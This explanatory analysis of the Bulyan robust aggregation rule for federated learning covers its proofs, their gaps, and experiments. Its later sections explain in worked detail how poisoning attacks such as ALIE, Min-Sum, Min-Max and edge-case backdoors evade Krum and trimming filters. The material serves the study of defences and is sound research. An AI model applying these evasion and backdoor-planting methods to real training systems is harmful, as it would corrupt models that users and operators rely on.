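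In the original version, with 25 clients and f = 5, attackers can make up as much as 20% of the clients, 33% of the selected updates and 100% of the averaged values. For example, suppose the ten honest values selected for a parameter are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the five attackers all send 7.5. Seven honest values lie below 7.5 and three above, so the median of the fifteen is 7.5. The five values nearest to it are the attackers', so the server's result is 7.5, compared with an honest average of 5.5.

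The attackers can't get an arbitrary value through this way, because a value must be near the median to survive, and the honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest values. They also won't always reach the ceiling, since that requires Krum to pick all of their updates.

Adding clients lowers the maximum share of averaged values that can be malicious. In the original version, at least one averaged value must be honest if n − 4f > f, or n > 5f. In the shorter version, the condition is n > 5f + 2. With 100 clients and f = 10, the original version averages 60 values for each parameter, of which at most 10 (17%) can be malicious. If a network only just meets n ≥ 4f + 3, the average includes almost no honest values to dilute the malicious ones.

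### What other rules need

| Rule | Smallest n | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 12 | Largest f with 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, Brute | 2f + 1 | 3 | 11 | 25 | 49 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | 2f + 3 | 5 | 13 | 27 | 48 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | 7 | 23 | 51 | 24 |

Any rule that only compares the submitted updates needs at least 2f + 1 clients. If half the clients are malicious, they can send a cluster of updates as consistent as the honest one, and the server can't tell which is which. Bulyan requires about twice that minimum because it filters the updates twice. The network of four hospitals that was too small for Krum would need three more members for Bulyan to tolerate one faulty member.

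Damaskinos and colleagues note that Draco, another method, protects against the same strong attackers with only 2f + 1 clients. In Draco, several clients compute gradients on the same data, and the server compares their answers to find the false ones. This takes 2f + 1 times as many gradient computations, and in their tests Draco processed updates at less than a tenth of the rate of the TensorFlow-based systems. Clients must also share a dataset and agree on its order, so Draco doesn't work for hospitals or phones that keep their data private. Bulyan needs more clients, but each one can use its own data and compute each gradient only once.

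### Choosing f

The server doesn't know how many clients are malicious, so it has to assume a number, f. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe f as a "contract" between the method's designer, who promises protection against up to f malicious clients, and the person who deploys it, who is responsible for choosing f well.

If the server sets f too low, the protection can fail completely. Suppose five of 23 clients are malicious and all send the same vector, far from the honest clients' updates, but the server has set f = 1. The shorter version of Bulyan selects 19 updates, drops two values for each parameter and averages the remaining 17.

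1. Krum's first 16 picks are honest, because the malicious vector scores badly.
2. Seven updates remain, two honest and five malicious. Krum counts 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 neighbours, and each malicious update has exactly four copies, so its score is zero.
3. Krum picks a malicious update. The number of copies and the number of neighbours both fall by one, so the next malicious update also scores zero. The last three picks are all malicious.
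4. The trimming drops two of the three malicious values and keeps the third.

The attackers now control one of the 17 averaged values, and by making it large enough they can move the parameter anywhere, as they could with plain averaging. With f = 5, the first filter would stop the same attack, because every malicious update's score would include at least two honest neighbours.

Underestimating the number of attackers slightly is less dangerous, at least against this crude attack. With f = 2, the five attackers would get two updates into the selection set, and trimming would drop both. In general, if the attackers send a identical updates, a − f − 1 of them enter the selection set. Trimming removes up to 2f values, so at least one malicious update survives if a is greater than 3f + 1. Otherwise the attack fails, but Bulyan's guarantee still doesn't apply when a is greater than f, and attackers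 who stay closer to the honest updates may do better.

If f is set higher than the actual number of attackers, the server discards more honest values, which makes each step noisier and leaves fewer honest values to dilute any malicious ones that get through. Suppose two of 25 clients are malicious. With f = 2, the original version averages 17 values for each parameter, of which at most two, or 12%, are malicious. With f = 5, it averages five values, and two malicious ones would be 40% of them. A higher f gives a wider margin against extreme updates but can give more influence to attackers who stay near the median.

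The effect on training speed is less clear. Damaskinos and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 19 clients, none of them malicious. They compared f = 1 with f = 4, the most that Bulyan allows for 19 clients. With Bulyan, the model learned slightly faster in elapsed time when f was 4. A higher f means fewer runs of Krum, so the server finished each round sooner, and this made up for the noisier steps. With Multi-Krum, rounds sped up even more, but not enough to make up for the noise, so the model learned slightly more slowly. The differences were smaller when clients used smaller samples of data. They caution that processing more updates per second does not always make a model learn faster.

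### When the server samples clients at random

Federated systems often have far more clients than they use in each round, so the server samples clients at random. In Bulyan's requirement, n is then the number of sampled clients, and the number of malicious clients among them varies from round to round.

Suppose 100 clients take part, 10 of them are malicious, and the server samples 23 per round. With 23 clients, f can be at most 5. A sample contains 2.3 malicious clients on average, but the chance of drawing six or more is about 0.9% in each round. Over 500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 99%, and it should happen four or five times on average. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, with f always at the largest value Bulyan allows.

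| Clients sampled from 100 | Largest f | Chance of more than f malicious in one round | Chance in at least one of 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 14% | almost 100% |
| 23 | 5 | 0.90% | 99% |
| 31 | 7 | 0.12% | 44% |
| 35 | 8 | 0.028% | 13% |
| 39 | 9 | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| 43 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At 43 the risk disappears, because f is then as large as the total number of malicious clients.

A round with one attacker too many doesn't automatically ruin the model. If six of the 23 clients are malicious and f = 5, their updates could form a majority of the 11 that the shorter version selects, and the median would no longer be safe. But all six would be selected only if they stayed fairly close to the honest updates, because even in the last run each malicious score includes at least one honest neighbour. The server loses the guarantee in such a round, and the harm depends on the attack and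 the learning rate.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyse this problem for robust aggregation in general. Their simplest case is a server that samples one client per round, so that training is safe only if every client it ever draws is honest. With 10% of clients malicious, the chance of that over 500 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²³. For larger samples they prove that the number of malicious clients stays at or below f in all T rounds, with probability at least p, if

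n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D(f/n, q),

where q is the malicious share of all clients, f/n lies between q and one half, and

D(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here, D is larger the further the tolerated share a is above the actual share q, and a larger D means a smaller sample is enough.

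If 10% of all clients are malicious, D in the formula is about 0.51 for a rule that tolerates attackers in nearly half the sample, but at most 0.09 for Bulyan, which tolerates them in less than a quarter. In a large population, Bulyan therefore needs a sample more than five times as big for the same assurance.

Allouah and colleagues consider a case with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 500 rounds. To be 99% sure that no round includes more than f malicious clients, they sample 26 clients per round and set f = 11. That works for the trimmed mean, which they used in their experiments, but with 26 clients Bulyan can tolerate only five malicious ones. Their formula also gives a sample size that is guaranteed to be large enough, but not the smallest that would work. Exact probabilities for the same case give a minimum of 15 clients per round for rules that need 2f + 1 clients, and 51 for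 Bulyan, with f = 12.

A sample can also be too small for any rule. Allouah and colleagues prove that below a certain size, some round will probably have a malicious majority. They tested this by training a network to recognise handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. The server mixed similar updates and then took a trimmed mean. Training failed when it sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. They did not test Bulyan, but it would need much larger samples in that setting, because 20% of the clients are malicious and Bulyan tolerates just under 25%. To ensure that no round had too many malicious clients for Bulyan, the server would have to sample at least 123 of the 150 clients every time.

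## What does the proof guarantee, and what does it leave open?

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in every round, each number in Bulyan's output stays close to the values that honest clients sent. They also prove that, over many rounds, training settles where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its average error. The second result holds only if honest updates vary little. Neither result rules out a backdoor, because a model can have the lowest possible error on ordinary data and still misbehave on inputs that never appear in it.

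### What Byzantine resilience means

The convergence result rests on a definition from the Krum paper, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient. Each honest update V is an independent random estimate of g that is right on average, and all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Up to f further updates can be anything, and may depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90°, if

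1. ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, and
2. for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the form E‖V‖ᵃ · E‖V‖ᵇ · …, whose exponents add up to r.

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, and E is an average over the data that honest clients draw. Both conditions must hold for the worst updates attackers could send, because E does not average over what attackers do. Condition 1 means that the average F points at least partly along the gradient, so a small step against F reduces the error on average. Condition 2 prevents F from occasionally being so large that a single step moves the model far off course.

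Blanchard and colleagues picture condition 1 as a ball of radius r around g. If E[F] lies inside the ball, the condition holds with sin α = r/‖g‖, but it can also hold when E[F] lies far outside. For example, with g = (1, 0) and E[F] = (0.8, 5), the condition holds for sin α = 0.2, an angle of about 12°, although the two vectors are 81° apart. Condition 1 doesn't limit error at right angles to the gradient, and condition 2 limits it only loosely, because condition 2's constants can be large. Krum can therefore meet the definition and still let through the spike that ruined the models in the 2018 experiments.

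A resilient rule makes the gradient shrink to zero as training goes on, provided that the error function is smooth and slopes upwards far from the origin, and that the learning rates add up to infinity while the sum of their squares stays finite. The experiments with Bulyan used a rate that falls off like 1/t, which meets the learning-rate condition, though a constant rate would not.

### How close each parameter stays to the honest values

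The second result is specific to Bulyan. Let σ² be the variance of a whole honest update, E‖V − g‖², and let G be Bulyan's output. For every parameter k and every honest client j,

E|G[k] − Vⱼ[k]| = O(σ/√d),

where O( ) hides a constant factor. The proof has four steps:

1. The selection set has at least 2f + 3 members and at most f are malicious, so the median for parameter k lies between honest values.
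2. Trimming drops the 2f values furthest from the median. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that at least f values on each side of the median are further out than any value B that survives, so B has an honest value below it and another above it.
3. B is then no further from client j's value than one of those two honest values is.
4. All three clients are honest, so their updates differ by a length of order σ. Dividing by √d gives the typical difference in one parameter, and an average of several such values of B obeys the same limit.

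Step 2 is not always true, because Bulyan drops the 2f values furthest from the median even if they are all on one side. Suppose there are seven clients and f = 1. For one parameter, the selected honest clients sent 0, 2, 5 and 5, the attacker, also selected, sent 7, and the two unselected honest clients sent 3 and 4. The median of the selected values is 5, so Bulyan drops 0 and 2 and averages 5, 5 and 7. The result, 5.67, is higher than any honest value.

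The damage to the proof is small, because only the constant changes. At least f of the 2f dropped values are honest, and no surviving value is further from the median than they are, so a surviving value can fall outside the range of honest values by at most the width of that range. The ordinary trimmed mean satisfies step 2 exactly, because it removes f values from each end. If a malicious value survives, at most f − 1 of the values removed from each end are malicious, so at least one honest value lies on each side of it.

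The hidden constant is not negligible either, because the honest values on either side of B may be the highest and lowest in the honest group. Among 30 normally distributed values, those two are about 4.1 standard deviations apart on average.

### What the bound means for a whole model

Step 4 assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the parameters. With d = 80,000 and σ = 1, evenly spread noise comes to 0.0035 per parameter. If all of it fell on 100 parameters, each would have noise of 0.1, giving attackers 28 times as much room to change those parameters. Real noise can't be perfectly even. In an image classifier, for example, a weight attached to a pixel that is always black, coded as zero, gets no gradient from the data. The argument supports only the claim that each output value stays within a few standard deviations of the honest values *for that parameter*, whatever that standard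 deviation is.

The paper's abstract also makes the improvement over Krum look larger than it is. It gives a margin of order √d for older rules and 1/√d for Bulyan, where d is the number of parameters, so the gain appears to be a factor of d. But the first margin is in units of the noise in one parameter, and the second is in units of the noise in the whole update. In units of one parameter's usual noise, Krum lets an attacker shift that parameter by about √d, and Bulyan by about 1. The gain is therefore a factor of about √d, which is about 283 for 80,000 parameters.

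Bulyan stops an attacker from putting a whole deviation into one parameter, but the attacker can still spread it across all of them. If each of d parameters is off by σ/√d, the whole output is off by √(d · σ²/d) = σ, as much as a typical honest update. Over 100 rounds, a deviation of length σ that always points the same way adds up to 100σ, while honest noise of the same length adds up to about 10σ because its direction changes each round, and later attacks use this difference.

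### From Krum's guarantee to Bulyan's

El Mhamdi and colleagues derive convergence from the corollary that if the base rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, Bulyan is too, with the same α. They argue that each selected update is the output of a run of the base rule, so on average it lies within ‖g‖ · sin α of the gradient g, and that an average of such updates does too.

The proof treats the successive picks as independent draws from one distribution, which they are not. Krum takes the most central update first, and each later run has to choose from what remains. Averaging alone doesn't require independence, since the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. But Krum's theorem assumes that the honest updates in each run are independent draws, and those left over from earlier runs are not. The last two runs of the original algorithm also have too few updates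 for the theorem to apply.

The corollary has a second gap. In its last step, Bulyan may use different clients for different parameters, so its output can be further from the gradient than any of the picks. For example, with seven clients, the shorter selection picks three updates and returns the median for each parameter. If the errors of the three picks are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each has length 1.41, but the output's error is (1, 1, 1), with length 1.73. In general, the output can be up to √(θ/β) times as far from the gradient as the furthest pick, which is 2.6 times for the original version with 39 clients and f = 9. The paper's proof therefore doesn't establish its claim that Bulyan keeps the output in a cone no wider than the base rule's.

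### How much noise the guarantee allows

Krum's theorem holds only if honest updates are accurate enough. Guerraoui and colleagues write the requirement as

κ² · E‖V − g‖² < ‖g‖²,

and give Bulyan the same constant as Krum:

κ² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For 39 clients and f = 9, the square bracket is 9 · 28 + 81 · 29 = 2,601. Dividing by 19 gives 136.9, so κ² = 2 · (30 + 136.9) = 333.8 and κ is about 18.3. The noise in an honest update must therefore be less than about one eighteenth of the gradient's length.

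This requirement is hard to meet because the noise falls only with the square root of the sample size. If a client's noise is as large as the gradient, the client needs 334 times as much data to meet the condition. In the original MNIST test, clients used 83 images per round, so each would need about 27,700 images per round, out of a training set of 60,000.

Strictly, the inequality must hold wherever the gradient is not zero. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise usually does not, so the inequality eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their theorem to mean that training reaches a "basin" where the gradient's length is at most κσ, and that attackers may use the noise there to bias the server's choice. Guerraoui and colleagues use a weaker condition, requiring the inequality only where the gradient is longer than some threshold.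 They prove that training then brings the gradient's length down to about that threshold.

They also list constants for other rules. With 39 clients and f = 9, these give:

| Rule | κ | Longest noise allowed, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Brute | 0.85 | 118% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.5 | 18% |
| Krum | 18.3 | 5.5% |
| Bulyan | 18.3 | 5.5% |

Bulyan is worse than the plain median by this measure, but the table compares proven guarantees rather than performance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with honest clients that added noise to protect their privacy, which makes it impossible for any rule to meet the strict condition. In one of the milder settings, with three malicious clients among 15 and the stronger of two attacks, Bulyan had the highest accuracy of the four robust rules. Some models learned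 reasonably well even when the weaker condition also failed.

The constant for Bulyan is also too optimistic for its repeated runs. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof that Krum's guarantee carries over to repeated picks "for large enough n", because κ then grows with n and the first run is the hardest case. In small networks the last run is the hardest. With f = 9, the last run of the shorter selection chooses from 21 updates, and the formula gives a constant of 44.6. The first run has a larger constant only with more than 911 clients.

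*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) identifies this need for low variance as the main weakness of existing defences. It uses momentum to reduce the variance, averaging each client's gradients over several rounds.

### The 2026 proof for Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness without assuming anything about how clients draw their data. Take any n updates and treat any n − f of them as the honest ones. Their robustness coefficient κ* is the smallest number for which

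‖F − honest average‖² ≤ κ* · (honest variance)

in every such case, where the honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.43 for 39 clients and f = 9.

In that network, their bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1.7 and 8.3. For Multi-Krum, which scores the updates once and here averages the 30 with the lowest scores, it lies between 1.7 and 5.2. (Their version of the score counts one more neighbour than the original.)

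These bounds show that the older condition was stricter than necessary. The honest average equals g in expectation, so E[F] lies within √κ* · σ of g. For Krum that distance is at most 2.9σ, so condition 1 of the resilience definition holds if the noise is less than about 35% of the gradient's length. The older proof required less than 5.5%.

The new proof by Bareilles and colleagues does not extend to Bulyan, which they mention only as an example of a method built on other rules. Their analysis covers a single round of scoring, and they leave the coefficients of the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems.

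A crude bound for Bulyan does follow from the corrected form of step 2 above. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest honest values for a parameter. Every value that Bulyan averages lies within 2R of the honest average, and R² is at most twice the sum of the squared honest deviations. Adding this up over all parameters gives

κ* ≤ 8(n − f),

or 240 for 39 clients and f = 9. Condition 1 then holds if the noise is less than about 6% as long as the gradient. This argument needs neither independent picks nor evenly spread noise, so it repairs the corollary. It works for any selection set with enough members, however, and so gives no credit to Krum's choice of updates. Bulyan's true coefficient is probably much smaller than 240, but finding it would require analysing the two filters together.

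### The original experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with 39 clients, 9 of them malicious. Under the spike attack, it performed as well as averaging did without an attack, over 500 rounds on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that trimming fixes the flaw it was meant to fix. But the spike is the easiest attack for Bulyan to stop, and an attacker who knew about the trimming would choose a different attack. The paper doesn't report how large the noise was compared with the gradient, so the results don't show whether the theorem's conditions held when Bulyan succeeded.

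When all 39 clients were honest, Bulyan did worse than plain averaging only when the clients used very small samples, because its output is noisier. Bulyan averages the three values nearest the median of 21, which gives almost the median itself. With normally distributed noise, a median of 21 values is about as accurate as an average of 13, so by a rough calculation, Bulyan's output is about as noisy as an average over 13 clients instead of 39. Each client would need roughly three times as much data to make up for that. Once samples are large enough, the extra noise no longer limits how fast the model learns.

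### Why convergence does not exclude a backdoor

The convergence theorem is about the average error on the honest clients' data. If a trigger never appears in that data, the model's behaviour on inputs that contain it doesn't affect that error or its gradient.

For example, suppose a model multiplies three input features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and adds the results, and the third feature is zero in all ordinary data. Changing the third weight to −5 doesn't affect the output for any ordinary input, but it changes the output for the triggered input (0, 0, 1) from 0.5 to −5. The two models have the same error on ordinary data, and if the gradient is zero for one, it is zero for the other.

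Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove a version of this for deep networks. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration that makes a trained network misclassify them. Suppose the attacker has chosen m inputs, and for each there is an alteration of size at most ε that produces the label the attacker wants. The theorem shows that the attacker could instead change the weights W of one layer so that the network gives those labels to the *unaltered* inputs. The change Δ has to satisfy two sets of equations:

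- Δx = 0 for the layer's input x on every ordinary example, so that nothing changes there.
- Δx = We for the layer's input x on each chosen example, where e is the shift in x that the adversarial alteration would have caused.

If the layer's inputs are linearly independent across all the examples, these equations have a solution, and the smallest one has size at most ε√m/ρ. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of those inputs, which is close to zero when the inputs are nearly dependent.

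The altered network gives the same outputs on the ordinary training examples, so it has the same training error. If the original weights minimise that error, so do the altered ones, and the gradient is zero at both. Bulyan's proof that training ends where the gradient is zero therefore doesn't rule out ending at the altered network.

The theorem relies on linear independence, which requires a layer at least as wide as the number of examples. The MNIST network in the Bulyan experiments had 100 hidden units, while the dataset has 60,000 images. In such a network, an attacker may be unable to add a backdoor without also changing some outputs on ordinary inputs. The theorem also shows only that backdoored weights exist, not that malicious clients could get past a filter and steer training toward them. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on Krum and Multi-Krum, but not on Bulyan.

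They also prove that this construction needs larger weight changes when the chosen inputs resemble ordinary ones, so they recommend inputs that are possible but rare, which they call edge cases. In one of their examples, the attacker takes photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are absent from CIFAR-10, and labels them as trucks.

No known efficient method can detect every possible backdoor by inspecting the finished model, because Wang and colleagues show that deciding whether a network agrees with a correct labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so tools that find common kinds of backdoor remain possible. The paper also argues that two networks can differ only in a region so small that a search guided by gradients would almost certainly miss it. The proof sketch defines this region as the inputs whose features average at least one half.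 Under its assumptions, that is half of all inputs, which is too large for the argument to work. The argument does work with a threshold of three quarters. For images with 784 pixels, fewer than one random input in 10⁴² would then fall in the region.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify backdoor attacks on federated learning by deviation, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters and robust aggregation rules, including Bulyan, work best against large deviations, while fine-tuning the model on a small set of trusted data works best against small ones. They conclude that any filter that accepts at least one update will also accept a backdoored update if its deviation is small enough.

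The reasoning is informal but hard to dispute, since a filter has to tolerate the normal differences between honest clients. But an update that gets past the filter may not plant a backdoor, because as its deviation shrinks to zero, it becomes an honest update. An attack needs a deviation small enough to pass and large enough to have an effect, and the theory does not establish that one exists for every model and filter. In experiments supporting their case, Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 existing defences using at most four malicious clients out of 20.

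The size of an update's deviation is not enough to predict whether it will pass Bulyan's filter, because trimming removes a large change to one parameter but not a change of the same overall size spread thinly over all of them.

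## How can small coordinated changes pass both stages?

Malicious clients can pass both of Bulyan's filters by all sending the same update, slightly offset from the average of the honest updates. Krum tends to select updates near the middle of the cluster, and trimming keeps values near the median, so an update that is slightly wrong in every parameter can be more likely to pass than most honest ones. Baruch and colleagues published this attack in *A Little Is Enough* in 2019, a year after Bulyan appeared, and later papers call it ALIE. The basic version lowers the model's accuracy, and a variant plants a backdoor.

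### How far the attackers can shift

For each parameter, let μ be the average of the honest values and σ their standard deviation. Every malicious client sends μ + zσ for every parameter, with the same z throughout. The attacker wants the largest z that the server will still accept.

Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the attackers control the median. Suppose s honest values lie beyond μ + zσ. If those s clients and the f malicious ones together form a majority, the median can't be closer to μ than the malicious value is. The attackers therefore need

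s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest "supporters". With 24 malicious clients out of 50, s is 2. The paper looks for the z that leaves two out of 50 normally distributed values further out, which is 1.75. This is slightly too generous, because only the 26 honest clients can be supporters. Two out of 26 gives z = 1.43.

By discarding honest updates, Bulyan's first filter can let attackers capture the median with a larger shift. Bulyan allows for less than a quarter of clients to be malicious, such as f = 12 out of 51. To capture the median of all 51 updates, the attackers would need 14 of the 39 honest clients as supporters, which limits z to 0.36. But the trimming step receives only the 27 updates that Krum picked. If all 12 malicious updates are among them, the attackers need just two supporters among the 15 honest ones, and z can rise to 1.11, about three times as large.

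Krum's choice also depends on z. If honest values vary independently, with the same standard deviation σ for each of the d parameters, the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², compared with 2dσ² between two honest ones. If z is below 1, malicious updates are closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other. Each malicious update also has f − 1 exact copies at distance zero. In a model with many parameters, Krum then picks all f malicious updates before any honest one.

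The attacker can estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest clients' updates, because malicious clients can compute honest updates from their own data. With 12 such updates, the error in the estimated average adds only about dσ²/12 to the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one, and Krum still selects the malicious updates over honest ones if z is below about 0.96.

The shift stays within Bulyan's guarantee for individual parameters, but the damage builds up because the shift has the same direction in every round, unlike honest errors. If a parameter's honest average is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, a shift of −0.5σ changes the result to −0.05, and the model moves the wrong way. The attack therefore works best when honest clients disagree a lot relative to the size of the gradient. Baruch and colleagues say this is why it did more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, an easier task on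 which clients soon agree on a direction.

### A quiet attacker among seven clients

In the earlier example with seven clients, the malicious client sent M (1.0, 5.0), and Krum gave that update by far the worst score. Suppose the malicious client sends (1.05, 1.05) instead, and the honest clients send the same updates as before. The table compares the scores in Krum's first pass, with the winner in bold.

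| Update | Score when M is (1.0, 5.0) | Score when M is (1.05, 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| A (1.0, 1.0) | **0.12** | 0.085 |
| B (1.1, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.145 |
| C (0.9, 1.1) | 0.14 | 0.085 |
| D (1.2, 1.0) | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| E (0.8, 1.0) | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| F (1.0, 1.2) | 0.22 | 0.165 |
| M | 61.70 | **0.080** |

M's squared distance is 0.005 to A and 0.025 to each of B, C, D and F, so its score, the sum over its four nearest neighbours, is 0.08. This is the lowest score, so Krum picks M before any honest update.

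Krum then picks C and B, and the remaining four updates tie for the last two places. Whichever two the server takes, M's value is among the three it averages for each parameter. If it takes A and D, the output is (1.05, 1.017), compared with an honest average of (1.0, 1.033). In the version of Bulyan that makes two fewer picks, selection stops after M, C and B, and the server returns the median of those three for each parameter, which is (1.05, 1.05), the same update the attacker sent.

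The error in this round is tiny, and one attacker among seven can't make it much larger without moving its own value out of the middle. But the attacker can repeat the same push in every round.

### What the shift did to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients and the same network designs as the original Bulyan experiments. On CIFAR-10, they made 20% of the clients malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The reported losses must be relative to that figure, since subtracting 66 percentage points for Krum would take accuracy below zero.

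| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The trimmed mean in this test trims updates the same way as Bulyan but has no Krum stage, so it provides the comparison missing from the 2018 experiments. Against this attack, selecting updates with Krum before trimming made the result worse.

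Another experiment in the paper helps show how much of the shift got past each defence. Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters with no defence in place, and accuracy fell to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a full one. Krum's 20% is close to the result for the full shift, as expected if Krum adopts a malicious update in nearly every round. Bulyan's 29% corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation.

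The order was the same on MNIST, with 24% of clients malicious and a shift of 1.5σ. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If 20% of clients shift their updates by 1σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. Plain averaging still isn't a good defence, because one client with an extreme update can set the result. For attackers who don't know which rule the server uses, Baruch and colleagues suggest that one malicious client send an extreme update to defeat averaging, while the rest send the small shift.

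The CIFAR-10 network had low accuracy even without an attack, so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a modern model would lose. They may also understate the harm, because the simulated server tested the model after every round and kept the best version.

### How exclusion can raise the attackers' share

Each honest update that Bulyan discards raises the attackers' share of those that remain. In the worst case described earlier, five malicious clients out of 25 supply every value in the final average.

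In *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues measured how close real attacks come to that ceiling. The paper first appeared in April 2024, but these figures come from a later revision that cites work from 2025. They trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave all clients similar data. The clients used momentum, which should make attacks harder. Without an attack, the model reached 87.6% accuracy under Bulyan.

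Besides accuracy, they report the escape ratio, which is the share of malicious values that survive the filtering, and the impact ratio, which is the share of values in the final average that are malicious.

One experiment ran ALIE against Bulyan with four sizes of shift. The escape ratio is easy to predict once Krum selects all five malicious updates. Özfatura and colleagues describe Bulyan's second stage as an ordinary trimmed mean, which here keeps places 6 to 10 of the 15 sorted values for each parameter. With a shift of 0.5σ, about 69% of the honest values, or seven of the ten, lie below the malicious ones. The five malicious values then occupy places 8 to 12, and the three in places 8, 9 and 10 survive. The calculated column below assumes that honest values are normally distributed and averages over how many of them could lie below the malicious ones.

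| Shift | Malicious updates selected | Escape ratio, calculated | Escape ratio, measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 100% | 71% | 73% | 47.1% |
| 0.5σ | 100% | 59% | 60% | 47.4% |
| 1σ | 100% | 32% | 29% | 32.8% |
| 1.5σ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.5% |

The close match suggests that the explanation is right. It also shows that the attack can work through the ordinary behaviour of the two filters, without any flaw in the software.

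Accuracy was lowest with a shift of 1σ, although fewer than a third of the malicious values survived, so a higher escape ratio doesn't always mean more damage. Each survivor moves the average further when the shift is larger. By a rough calculation, the malicious values contribute 0.73 × 0.25σ = 0.18σ to the result with the smallest shift and 0.29σ with a shift of 1σ.

The attack failed completely at 1.5σ because the malicious updates were too far from the honest ones. In a network of this size, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Four of a malicious update's neighbours are identical copies that add nothing to its score, so an update shifted by zσ scores about 14(1 + z²)dσ². An honest update scores about 18 × 2dσ², so the malicious score is lower only if z is below 1.25.

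That calculation is for a single round of scoring, as in the Multi-Krum selection that Özfatura and colleagues describe. The original Bulyan scores the remaining updates again after each pick, which would make malicious updates more likely to be selected. As honest updates leave the pool, each copy's score includes fewer distances to honest neighbours, and by the same calculation Bulyan would eventually select about three of the five malicious updates. Trimming would then remove nearly all their values, because 1.5σ is too far from the median.

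### Attacks that adjust their size

ALIE fixes z in advance. Min-Sum and Min-Max, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, instead search in every round for the largest shift that stays within a distance limit. In Min-Sum, the malicious update's total distance to the honest updates can't exceed the largest total distance from any one honest update to the others. In Min-Max, the malicious update's distance to any honest update can't exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. A single unusual pair of honest clients can make this second limit very loose, so Min-Max generally produces larger shifts.

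Özfatura and colleagues add a hybrid attack that applies ALIE's small shift to most parameters and a shift of 1.5σ to the rest, about 0.5% of the total. The attacker chooses these few with a neural network pruning method that identifies the weights that matter most to the output. If σ were the same for every parameter, the larger shifts would raise the squared distance to an honest update by only about 1%, too little for Krum to detect.

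The next table gives the impact ratio and accuracy for each rule, and the escape ratio for Bulyan. Multi-Krum here averages 18 updates, and the trimmed mean averages 15 values for each parameter.

| Attack | Multi-Krum: impact, accuracy | Trimmed mean: impact, accuracy | Bulyan: escape | Bulyan: impact | Bulyan: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 28%, 55.8% | 33%, 72.8% | 88% | 73% | 47.1% |
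| Hybrid | 28%, 16.3% | 33%, 33.4% | 87% | 70% | 31.3% |
| Min-Sum | 28%, 55.1% | 28%, 47.5% | 73% | 48% | 41.1% |
| Min-Max | 13%, 61.0% | 12%, 45.0% | 6% | 4% | 69.4% |

Under the ALIE attack, malicious clients made up a fifth of all clients but supplied almost three quarters of the values in Bulyan's average. Either filter alone would have limited them to about a third. Özfatura and colleagues conclude that Krum was removing honest clients instead of malicious ones, which weakened the trimming that followed.

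Min-Max, by contrast, made shifts large enough for Multi-Krum to exclude more than half of the malicious updates, and Bulyan's trimming removed most of the remaining malicious values. Bulyan did better than either of its parts alone, but it still lost about 18 points of accuracy, even though only 4% of the averaged values were malicious. That 4% is an average over all of training, so the attackers' share may have been much higher in some rounds or for some parameters.

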